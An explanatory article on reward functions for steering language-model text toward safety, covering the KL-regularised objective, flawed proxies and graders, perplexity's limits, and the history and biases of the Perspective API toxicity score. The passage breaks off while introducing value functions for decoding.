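# Reward functions for steering text generation toward safety and other objectives, and the problem of measuring them

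## How an objective becomes a number that steers text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To generate text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. A model therefore assigns probabilities to an enormous number of possible answers to any one question, and some of those answers may be dangerous.

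Steering means changing that distribution to favour texts with a property people want, such as politeness or working code. Often the property is safety, meaning roughly that the text does not abuse its reader or help anyone do harm. Steering methods need a number for each text, which a reward function provides. The reward function R(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x, and a higher score means the response is closer to the stated objective. It can be a formula, a program that runs tests, or a second model that imitates human ratings. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward function as an external evaluator that may be a black box, so the steering method receives only the score. The base model is the model that steering starts from, and in practice it often already follows instructions.

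### The score and what it stands for

The true objective is what people want from a steered model, such as text that really is safe. A computer can't calculate this directly, so it calculates a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the objective. Many systems use a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call even a reward model "always a proxy".

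An older experiment shows how far a proxy can diverge from its objective. In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) trained a system to write questions that could be answered from a given Wikipedia passage. Their proxy for answerability was a separate question-answering model's confidence in the answer it picked out. Training raised that score, but the share of questions that human raters judged answerable, on 200 test documents, fell from 0.67 to 0.46. Many questions in the question-answering model's own training data ask for a date, so it gave high confidence to anything of the form "what year". After training, 45% of the system's questions took that form, up from 11%. A companion system trained on several rewards at once produced "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?", which received a high answerability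 score.

A reward for relevance did much better in the same study. It correlated more closely with human ratings before training, and training on it improved the questions on every quality it was meant to help. Xie and colleagues recommend checking that correlation before any training. This seems right, though a correlation measured on ordinary text may not hold once steering produces unusual text. Overoptimisation occurs when steering pushes a proxy so hard that the true objective gets worse while the proxy still rises.

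### The standard objective and its solution

Korbak and colleagues explain why maximising the average reward fails even when R is perfect. If one text scores highest, the distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on that text, so the model returns it every time. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse, with repetitive and less fluent output, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

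The usual remedy is to charge the steered model for moving away from the base model. Write p for the base model's distribution and q for the steered one. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far q has moved:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) · ln [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

The sum runs over all responses y. It is an average, over the texts the steered model writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier those texts have become. It equals zero only when q and p are the same. Writing something the base model almost never writes is expensive, while dropping something the base model often writes can be fairly cheap. The standard objective is then to choose q so as to

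maximise E[R(x, y)] − λ · KL(q ‖ p)

where E[R] is the average reward under q and the penalty weight λ is the price per unit of KL divergence. A small λ means strong steering. (Some papers use the inverse. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the letter β stands for 1/λ.)

This problem has an exact solution:

q*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

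Take each response's base probability, multiply it by exp(R/λ), and divide by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to one. The derivation in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a shorter route that needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. From the definition of q*,

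ln(q/q*) = ln(q/p) − R/λ + ln Z

Average both sides over texts drawn from q, multiply by λ and rearrange:

E[R] − λ · KL(q ‖ p) = λ · ln Z(x) − λ · KL(q ‖ q*)

The left side is the objective. On the right, Z(x) does not depend on q, so q can affect only the last term, which reaches its best value, zero, exactly when q equals q*. The equation also measures how well a real method has done, because the method falls short of the best possible value by λ times its distance from q*.

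The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The first is fluent and unsafe, the second is fluent and safe, and the third is garbled and safe. A safety score should give both safe responses 1.0, but the score in this example gives the fluent one 0.8, perhaps because that response names the hazard it warns about.

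| Response | Base probability | R | Result at λ = 1 | Result at λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.1, both safe responses at R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, unsafe | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Fluent, safe | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Garbled, safe | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

At λ = 1, the multipliers exp(R/λ) are 1, about 2.23 and about 2.72. The products are 0.70, 0.556 and 0.136, which sum to 1.392. Dividing each product by that sum gives the fourth column. Steering this weak leaves half of the output unsafe. At λ = 0.1, the multipliers become 1, about 2,981 and about 22,026. The unsafe response almost disappears, and garbled text becomes the most common output.

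A scoring error of 0.2 caused this result. Steering multiplies the odds between any two responses by the exponential of their gap in R divided by λ. Here that factor is exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4 in favor of the garbled response, which outweighs the base model's five-to-one preference for the fluent safe one. The garbled response becomes the more likely of the two once λ falls below about 0.12. With the scores corrected, the same strong steering produces the fluent safe response 83% of the time.

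Removing the unsafe response entirely, while leaving the other two in their original proportions, would require a KL divergence of about 1.20. The steered distribution at λ = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 1.67, and the excess comes from shifting probability toward the garbled response.

### Closeness to the base model as a stand-in for fluency

The KL penalty protects fluency without measuring grammar or sense. The base model mostly writes fluent text, so garbled text is mostly improbable and is penalized heavily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the starting model as carrying fluency, instruction-following and a general sense of what a reasonable response looks like. It adds that a reward model's scores are more trustworthy near the base model, because the reward model learned from texts of a certain kind. Far from the base model the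 scores may be arbitrary, and training a model to score well can lead it there.

This substitution is imprecise because an original sentence and a garbled one of equal probability receive the same penalty. The penalty therefore also discourages good but unusual writing.

To check fluency afterwards, most studies report perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, per token:

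perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln P(token i | earlier tokens) )

for a text of N tokens. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a handy reading: at perplexity k the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. Researchers commonly treat lower as better, and there the trouble starts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took well-written Wikipedia text and repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. Deleting only the final punctuation mark raised it from 169 to 280 (on a slightly different set of passages). Nor do people write at the lowest possible perplexity. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human text scored 23.69, and over-smooth rewrites by the model Mistral-7B scored 9.03.

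These faults do the most damage in steered text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of steering models toward a topic or away from toxicity, using a large language model to judge fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero. One model steered toward carrots kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is very predictable. Another produced an elegant line about the whisper of a sock in a drawer, the sort of sentence that gets a worse perplexity score. A much simpler statistic, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Low perplexity therefore proves little about a steered model, and high perplexity is a reason to read the text.

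The alternative to relying on closeness is to put fluency into R itself. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran, 2022) describes a system that rewrites sentences in another style, for example turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one. Its reward for each token is a weighted sum of three scores, with weight 2.0 for style, 1.0 for keeping the content and 0.5 for fluency, where fluency is the probability that a language model gives the token. The weights, which were set by hand, determine how much a gain in one score can make up for a loss in another. For a token that carries style, a rise of 0.25 in the style classifier's probability offsets the loss of the entire fluency score. People rated the system's output as more fluent after training than before, so these weights did no visible harm there, but the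 method provides no way to determine what they should be.

A fluency term is another proxy. Xie and colleagues used negative perplexity as one of their rewards, to measure fluency. Training on it raised human fluency ratings only from 3.98 to 4.07 out of 5, while training on their relevance reward, which had no fluency term, raised them to 4.24.

### Three ways to apply a reward

The formula for q* describes a target but does not produce text, because nobody can list every possible response and compute Z(x). Korbak and colleagues separate the task of choosing the target from the task of reaching it, which is useful because either can go wrong alone.

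Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes responses, each response is scored by its reward minus the KL penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is the main procedure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned raw language models into assistants. The training takes a lot of compute but is done only once, and steering the text afterwards takes little.

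Best-of-n does not change the model. The base model writes n responses, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. There is no λ, so n sets the strength of the steering. In the example above, the garbled response wins whenever it is among the n responses, which happens just over half the time when n = 14. Writing each answer takes n times as much computation.

The third way adjusts word choices during writing. Because the reward exists only for finished text, this requires some way to connect it to the next token, such as a value function V, which estimates the expected final reward of a partly written text. Another option is to change the model's internal activations as it writes. Entesari and colleagues draw responses to the prompt, score them, and use the scores to adjust small additions to the activations over several rounds. On 100 prompts from a collection of human preferences,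 their method reached an average best reward of 9.60, with a drift from the base model of 47.5 on a KL-based measure. Without any penalty, the reward was lower, at 9.31, and the drift was more than three times as large, at 162.2. Best-of-256 reached a reward of 8.89. These rewards call for some caution because the same reward model guided the search and scored the results.

Macocco and colleagues found that whenever activation methods made a model talk about a chosen topic, fluency dropped sharply. However, the methods were better than prompting or fine-tuning at removing toxicity. They had little effect on topic in models that had already learned to follow instructions.

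### Graders and their errors

In real systems, an error like the 0.2 in the example usually comes from a grader, a classifier or language model that scores responses in place of a person because training needs more responses scored than people can read. Many safety graders are guard models, which companies also use to block harmful prompts and replies. A guard model reads a conversation and outputs a verdict word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To get a number, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) exponentiates the model's raw scores for the verdict words and divides each result by the sum of the results.

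That number can be read as a probability only if the grader is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the texts it gives a 0.7 probability of being harmful are harmful. The usual test sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Liu and colleagues ran this test on nine guard models. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and an error above 10% is usually considered poor. Most of the guard models they examined closely gave the bulk of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

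Newer guards do better, but the improvement is uneven. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its own guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was the best of all the guards at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had an error of 4.3%, while one that reasons before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one.

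How much this matters depends on how the reward is applied. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the grader only needs to rank replies well. The factor exp(R/λ) uses the gaps between scores, which an overconfident grader exaggerates. A grader that answers only zero or one gives a slightly careless reply the same score as a recipe for poison.

Checking a grader means comparing it with people, who disagree among themselves. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement rates from well-known projects that range from 63% to 77%. These rates overstate how well the raters agree, because two people who choose between two texts by coin toss agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect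 agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a raw 72% becomes a kappa of 0.44. The correction is larger when one answer dominates, because two raters who each call 90% of texts safe at random agree 82% of the time. By a common convention, values above 0.60 are substantial and values near 0.80 are very good. Macocco and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit for near misses, and found 0.86 between people and their model judge on toxicity but 0.62 on fluency. The human raters had averaged 0.82 with one another across the qualities they scored.

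Graders also tend to mistake harmless requests for harmful ones they resemble. Refusing such requests is called over-refusal. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard, a strong guard on ordinary benchmarks, flagged 23% of them, and a small version of Granite Guardian flagged 72%. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but it also missed a lot of harmful text. If such a grader supplies R, the steered model will make the same mistakes. A reward that measures only safety gives the highest score to a model that refuses everything.

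### Why safety is harder to score than code

Entesari and colleagues tried their method on two kinds of reward, a preference model's rating of a reply and the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) that a piece of generated code passed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that the mathematics is identical and only the source of the reward differs. That source greatly affects how far anyone can trust the number. A test suite can be incomplete, but whether a program passes it is a matter of fact. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that a reward for text in general is hard to build because it must work across a huge range of possible outputs.

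Korbak and colleagues note that the raters behind many reward models came from the United States and Southeast Asia and may be biased about varieties of language. They add that disagreements among raters make it doubtful that there is a single right answer for a reward model to learn.

Whether text is harmful also depends on context. A medicine's lethal dose is routine information for a nurse but dangerous for someone in crisis, and the prompt may not reveal which of them is asking. Surface cues are a poor substitute for that context. Lek and colleagues found that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could flip a guard model's verdict.

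Finally, the harm happens outside the text. Whether a set of instructions injures anyone depends on who reads them, what they do next and what they could have found elsewhere. R(x, y) takes only a prompt and a response as input, so a grader can only estimate those effects from the wording, based on similar texts in its training examples.

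## A toxicity score as the reward: Perspective API

Perspective API is a free web service that other programs can call. It takes a piece of text and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. Researchers soon started using it on language models, and it became the usual way to check whether a model had become less abusive. Some researchers also trained models directly on its score.

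Toxicity is a much narrower objective than safety, since a polite explanation of how to poison someone would probably get a low toxicity score. Perspective API is still a good first case because few graders have had so many people look for their faults.

### From readers' ratings to a number

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The staff left thinking that abuse drives people out of conversations, and they built that idea into their definition of toxicity. The service's home page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion.

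The score comes from human ratings. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a collection of comments that Jigsaw showed to 3 to 10 raters each. If seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model trained on such data should learn to give similar comments a score of about 0.7. A score of 0.9 therefore means that more readers would call the text toxic than at 0.7, not necessarily that the text is worse. The service also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, but most research on language models uses only the general toxicity score. Subtracting that score from 1 turns it into a reward.

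Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team that built Perspective API, advises on its project page against using the service for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggests uses such as helping human moderators decide what to read first. Using the scores as a training reward is riskier than automated moderation, because no person looks at the individual scores and training moves the model toward any text whose reward is mistakenly high.

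### How RealToxicityPrompts measures a model

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the score to test language models in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took about 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, cut each sentence in half, and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic, and the other 77,000 or so count as non-toxic. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each continuation.

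Two metrics summarize these scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the probability of toxicity was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. The much larger GPT-3 did about the same.

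The figure of 0.48 is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is flagged as toxic, so the share of all continuations that are flagged is much lower. If every prompt carried the same risk and that share were r, the probability would be 1 − (1 − r)^25. Setting this to 0.48 gives an r of about 2.6%. The true share is somewhat higher because prompts differ in risk, but most continuations of harmless prompts were harmless.

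Swear words explain only part of the problem. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from using a list of profanities and slurs, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt was toxic fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Training the model further on non-toxic web pages instead lowered it to 0.23.

They also compared Perspective's verdicts with their own, which agreed 88% of the time on 100 documents written by people and 80% of the time on 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation was 0.83 for the human documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. Jigsaw had trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, so text from a language model differed from the training data even before anyone steered it.

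### Quark: training on the score

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective's score as a reward, with 1 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text. Quark is a reinforcement learning method, but it avoids most of the usual machinery by sorting texts into groups. Starting from a large version of GPT-2 and 85,000 training prompts, it works as follows:

1. The model writes continuations of the prompts, Perspective scores them, and the program stores them in a pool.
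2. The program sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own marker, a special token that goes in front of the prompt.
3. The model trains on all five groups, learning to predict each text from its prompt and its group's marker. A KL penalty keeps it near the base model.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best group's marker in front of the prompt. Perspective scores these too, they join the pool, and the program sorts again.

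After training, the model always receives the best group's marker. It has learned what both toxic and clean text look like, and the marker indicates which kind to write.

The KL penalty here runs in the opposite direction from the one in the standard objective. It is KL(p ‖ q), calculated at each token, so dropping a word that the base model often uses incurs the largest penalty.

Quark lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.520 to 0.035 on 10,000 non-toxic test prompts. The perplexity of the output, measured with a larger version of GPT-2, rose only from 11.31 to 12.47. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this job, reached 0.044 with a perplexity of 14.27. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test's toxicity scores, so the human ratings matter more. Raters who compared pairs of texts picked Quark's as less toxic 21% of the time and the original model's 7% of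 the time, and had no preference in the other 72%. That many ties seems reasonable, given how little of GPT-2's original output was toxic. Raters also found Quark's text slightly more fluent.

Lu and colleagues then tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed. Training only on the best-scoring group gave the best reward of any version, with a probability of toxicity of 0.014, compared with 0.035 for the full method on the same validation prompts. But perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the text became more repetitive, with the number of different two-word sequences relative to text length falling from 0.79 to 0.43. Removing the KL penalty raised perplexity only to 13.29. In Quark, learning from good and bad text together therefore seems to have preserved fluency more than the penalty did.

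They also warn that a model trained this way inherits the API's biases. Their experiments don't measure how much bias it inherits, but an earlier study looked for this effect.

### What remained after strong detoxification

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) tested three methods, alone and together, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

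The first method was to filter the training data. The researchers deleted every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The second method was to filter the output, using a form of best-of-n that can stop early. The model writes up to four continuations and stops at the first that a separate toxicity classifier scores below 0.01. If none passes, the program returns the lowest-scoring one. The third method was PPLM, one of several token-by-token steering methods that their inventors or users tested with Perspective.

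| Model | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Rated grammaticality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

By the field's own measure, this nearly solved the problem. Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate the texts for toxicity. They used 300 texts for most settings, and at least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each text. The average human rating fell roughly in step with the average automatic score, so the steering worked.

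Among the texts that still scored high, however, people and the classifier had parted ways. After strong detoxification, most texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. For the unsteered model on toxic prompts, the rank correlation between human and automatic scores in that top band was 0.65. For the model with strictly filtered training data it was 0.13. (High scores had become rare by then. With all three methods combined, only three texts in the top band were left to rate.)

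One example, a description of a pale ale, scored 0.90, and another, an advertisement for double bass lessons, scored 0.95. Five of the seven examples that Welbl and colleagues print contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, which probably caused the high scores.

Other, more troubling false alarms came from texts that mentioned identity groups. Of the flagged texts from the model trained on strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unsteered model. One of the researchers read 50 random flagged texts that contained the word and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces this kind of error to Perspective's training data. Most comments there that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, usually because someone was attacking that group,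 so the classifier learned to treat the names themselves as signs of toxicity.

The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Welbl and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 across all their ratings. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and is interpreted much like Cohen's kappa. A value of 0.48 is mediocre, though typical for this kind of task. Raters could not tell from the instructions whether to count sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes, quotations of abuse, or rudeness toward Nazis as toxic. In repeated surveys during the task, 62% of the raters said at least once that it was worse for their well-being than similar tasks without toxic text, which helps explain why researchers were so eager for an automatic score.

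### What the filtering cost

The grammar column in the table barely changes, and neither do the ratings for whether the text made sense and stayed on topic. PPLM sometimes produces degenerate text, but Welbl and colleagues removed the worst of it before the raters saw the texts. A reader looking at single texts would notice almost no loss of quality.

The language-model loss, which here measures how well the steered model predicts documents that people wrote, gives a different result. Strict filtering of the training data raised the loss per token by 7%, from 2.30 to 2.47, on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. On the most toxic documents, it rose by 34%, from 2.62 to 3.52. Loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity rose from about 10 to 12 on the least toxic documents and from about 14 to 34 on the most toxic.

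Part of the second increase is intended, since a model that assigns abuse a low probability will write less of it. However, a toxicity detector built on the filtered model's internal representations was slightly less accurate. The 7% is harder to justify. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

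Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the model already predicted badly, than on tweets in what the dataset calls White-aligned English.

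This may be because a filter based on Perspective removes more African-American English. Perspective scored 27.9% of the tweets in that dialect above 0.5, against 15.4% of the others. The same bias affects the test. When the unsteered model continued tweets in the two dialects, the probability of toxicity, measured with Perspective, was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for the other. Human raters found the continuations about equally toxic, at 0.11 and 0.10.

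### A filter can hide from the loss

The loss showed these side effects, but Welbl and colleagues also prove that it can miss much larger ones.

Suppose a filter reads each finished text x and accepts it with probability c(x). If it rejects the text, the model writes another. Texts that look fine always pass, and flagged texts pass with a small probability ε. If p is the model's distribution before filtering, the distribution afterwards is

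q(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

This is the formula for q* from the standard objective, with c(x) in place of exp(R/λ). Z is the average acceptance probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and c(x) is never below ε. Therefore q(x) ≥ ε · p(x). Take the negative logarithm of both sides and divide by the number of tokens n:

loss per token after filtering ≤ loss per token before + ln(1/ε)/n

With ε = 1/4 and n = 100, the last term is 1.386/100, or about 0.014, so perplexity rises by at most 1.4% no matter what the filter rejects.

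Even a much harsher filter would raise the loss only slightly. If a filter blocked all but one in 100 million texts that mention an actress, the model would in practice never write about actresses. Yet its loss per token on a 1,000-token article about an actress would rise by no more than 0.018, because the filter lowers the article's probability only once and the loss averages that reduction over all 1,000 tokens.

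A small rise in loss is therefore only weak evidence of safety, although a large rise is good evidence of damage. The other common use of perplexity, scoring the model's own output as Lu and colleagues did, would not catch this filter either, because articles about other subjects can be just as fluent. To detect missing topics, evaluators have to count the topics in the model's output or prompt for the missing ones. The proof covers only filters applied to finished text, but Welbl and colleagues argue that training on filtered data could hide similar changes.

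### What the score left out

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training data. Most of the others used it to study online discussion or as a baseline for new classifiers.

Hartmann and colleagues first criticize the definition of toxicity. The published definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, but the instructions for raters let either condition suffice. A swear word in a friendly exchange could then count as toxic even though nobody would leave over it. It is also uncertain whether toxic text drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

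Perspective also scores text without information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before, and it uses only the first 501 characters. The clearest failures occur when someone quotes an insult to condemn it. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, an outside test found that Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of such texts correctly.

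Perspective can give the same content different toxicity scores in different languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their machine translations into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A moderator who removed everything above a fixed threshold would have removed four times as many tweets in German as in English.

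Any grader has blind spots, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's were so persistent because researchers used the same tool to filter training data, label examples for training other classifiers, and grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, the filter removes that text, the model stops producing it, and the model then scores better on the test. Welbl and colleagues avoided part of this loop by using a separate classifier to filter outputs, but they filtered the training data with Perspective, reasoning that it best matched the test. The problem came to light only because they also used human raters.

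### Is the score a probability?

Researchers disagree about whether the Perspective API score can be read as a probability of toxicity. Gehman and colleagues write that it can, because the score is calibrated, and Welbl and colleagues agree. Hartmann and colleagues call the score uncalibrated, and Nogara and colleagues write that it has no absolute meaning.

Both sides have a point, because scores are calibrated for a particular collection of texts. Jigsaw adjusted the raw scores with isotonic regression, a method that keeps their order and maps them onto observed frequencies. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the dataset used for this adjustment was half toxic and half non-toxic. About 70% of the texts that score 0.7 should be toxic in a collection like that, but the percentage is different in real text, where far less than half is toxic.

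Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. On a balanced set, the odds s/(1 − s) implied by a score s come entirely from the text itself. In a collection where a share π of texts is toxic, those odds must be multiplied by the odds of π:

odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) · π/(1 − π)

This assumes that toxic and harmless texts in the new collection each resemble their counterparts in the old one. For s = 0.7, the first factor is 2.33. If 5% of the texts are toxic, the odds that a text with this score is toxic are 0.123, a probability of 11%. If 1% are toxic, the probability is 2.3%, and it reaches only 8% for a score of 0.9.

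So the score was calibrated for a mixture of texts that almost nobody studies. The same arithmetic explains some of DeepMind's false alarms. Detoxification lowers π, the share of texts that are toxic, so a text with a given score is less likely to be toxic after steering than before, even if the classifier is just as good. The classifier's bias against certain words and dialects adds more false alarms.

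This problem doesn't affect Quark because, like best-of-n, it uses only the order of the scores, which the correction leaves unchanged. It does affect RealToxicityPrompts, whose results all depend on whether a text's score crosses 0.5. This kind of correction doesn't help with German, where a harmless sentence can get a higher toxicity score than a rude English one, because fixing that would require changing the order.

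### A yardstick that changed, and then closed

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, often without announcing it. It had good reasons to, since slurs change and the early versions had known biases, but users could not stay on an old version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts texts. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% fall, although these counts give 46%. Of the roughly 25,000 full sentences that had once scored 0.75 or more, about 5,000 still did.

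Published comparisons also changed. Stanford's HELM benchmark, which ranked 37 language models, had been running for about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored outputs. On its main toxicity measure, 24 models changed places, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same texts.

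The drift tended to make new methods look better than older ones. Researchers often copied the figures for older methods from earlier papers and scored only their own output, using a later and more lenient version of the classifier. Part of any improvement could then come from the change in the classifier. Many also kept the 2020 labels that divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic but scored continuations with a newer version, which made models look less toxic than they would have if both had been scored with the same version. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs and rescore all the outputs they compare at the same time.

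That remedy will be unavailable after 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has shrunk. However, a replication study from May 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, still used Perspective to score all its generated text.

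From January 2027, nobody will be able to score new texts or rescore old ones with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores, collected between May and August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Researchers can use these scores to check how closely a replacement matches Perspective on the same texts, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored a new model's output.

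If researchers released the texts their models generated, anyone can rescore them alongside new ones using an open classifier whose version stays fixed. Otherwise, only the published score is left. Quark's 0.035 comes from Perspective as it stood between January and May 2022, while DeepMind's 0.08 comes from an earlier version, with a different base model and different prompts. Comparing the two scores therefore gives almost no evidence about which method works better.

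## Scoring text while it is being written: reward-augmented and value-filtered decoding

Quark and the output filters in DeepMind's study relied on scores for finished texts. But a model writes one token at a time, and R(x, y) scores only complete answers. A reply that begins "To open a locked car without the key, first" may go on to help a stranded driver or a thief. To steer the reply at that point, a program has to estimate how the finished text will score.

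Decoding is the process of choosing each next token. Methods that intervene during decoding don't change the model's weights, so one reward model can steer several language models, and an operator can adjust the strength of the steering between requests.

### A value for an unfinished text

The value function V supplies the estimate. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a response (a prefix),

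V(x, y₁…yₜ) = the average of R(x, y) over all the ways the base model might finish the response

with likelier endings counting for more. To measure V directly, one could let the base model finish the text 100 times and score every result. If R is 1 for safe text and 0 for unsafe text, and 83 of the 100 endings are safe, V is about 0.83. With such a reward, V is simply the probability that the text will end up safe. A hundred endings for every candidate token would take far too long, so practical methods train a model to predict V.

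The V of a prefix also equals the average V after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. V therefore stays the same on average when the base model writes without steering. A token changes V only if it provides information about how the text will end.

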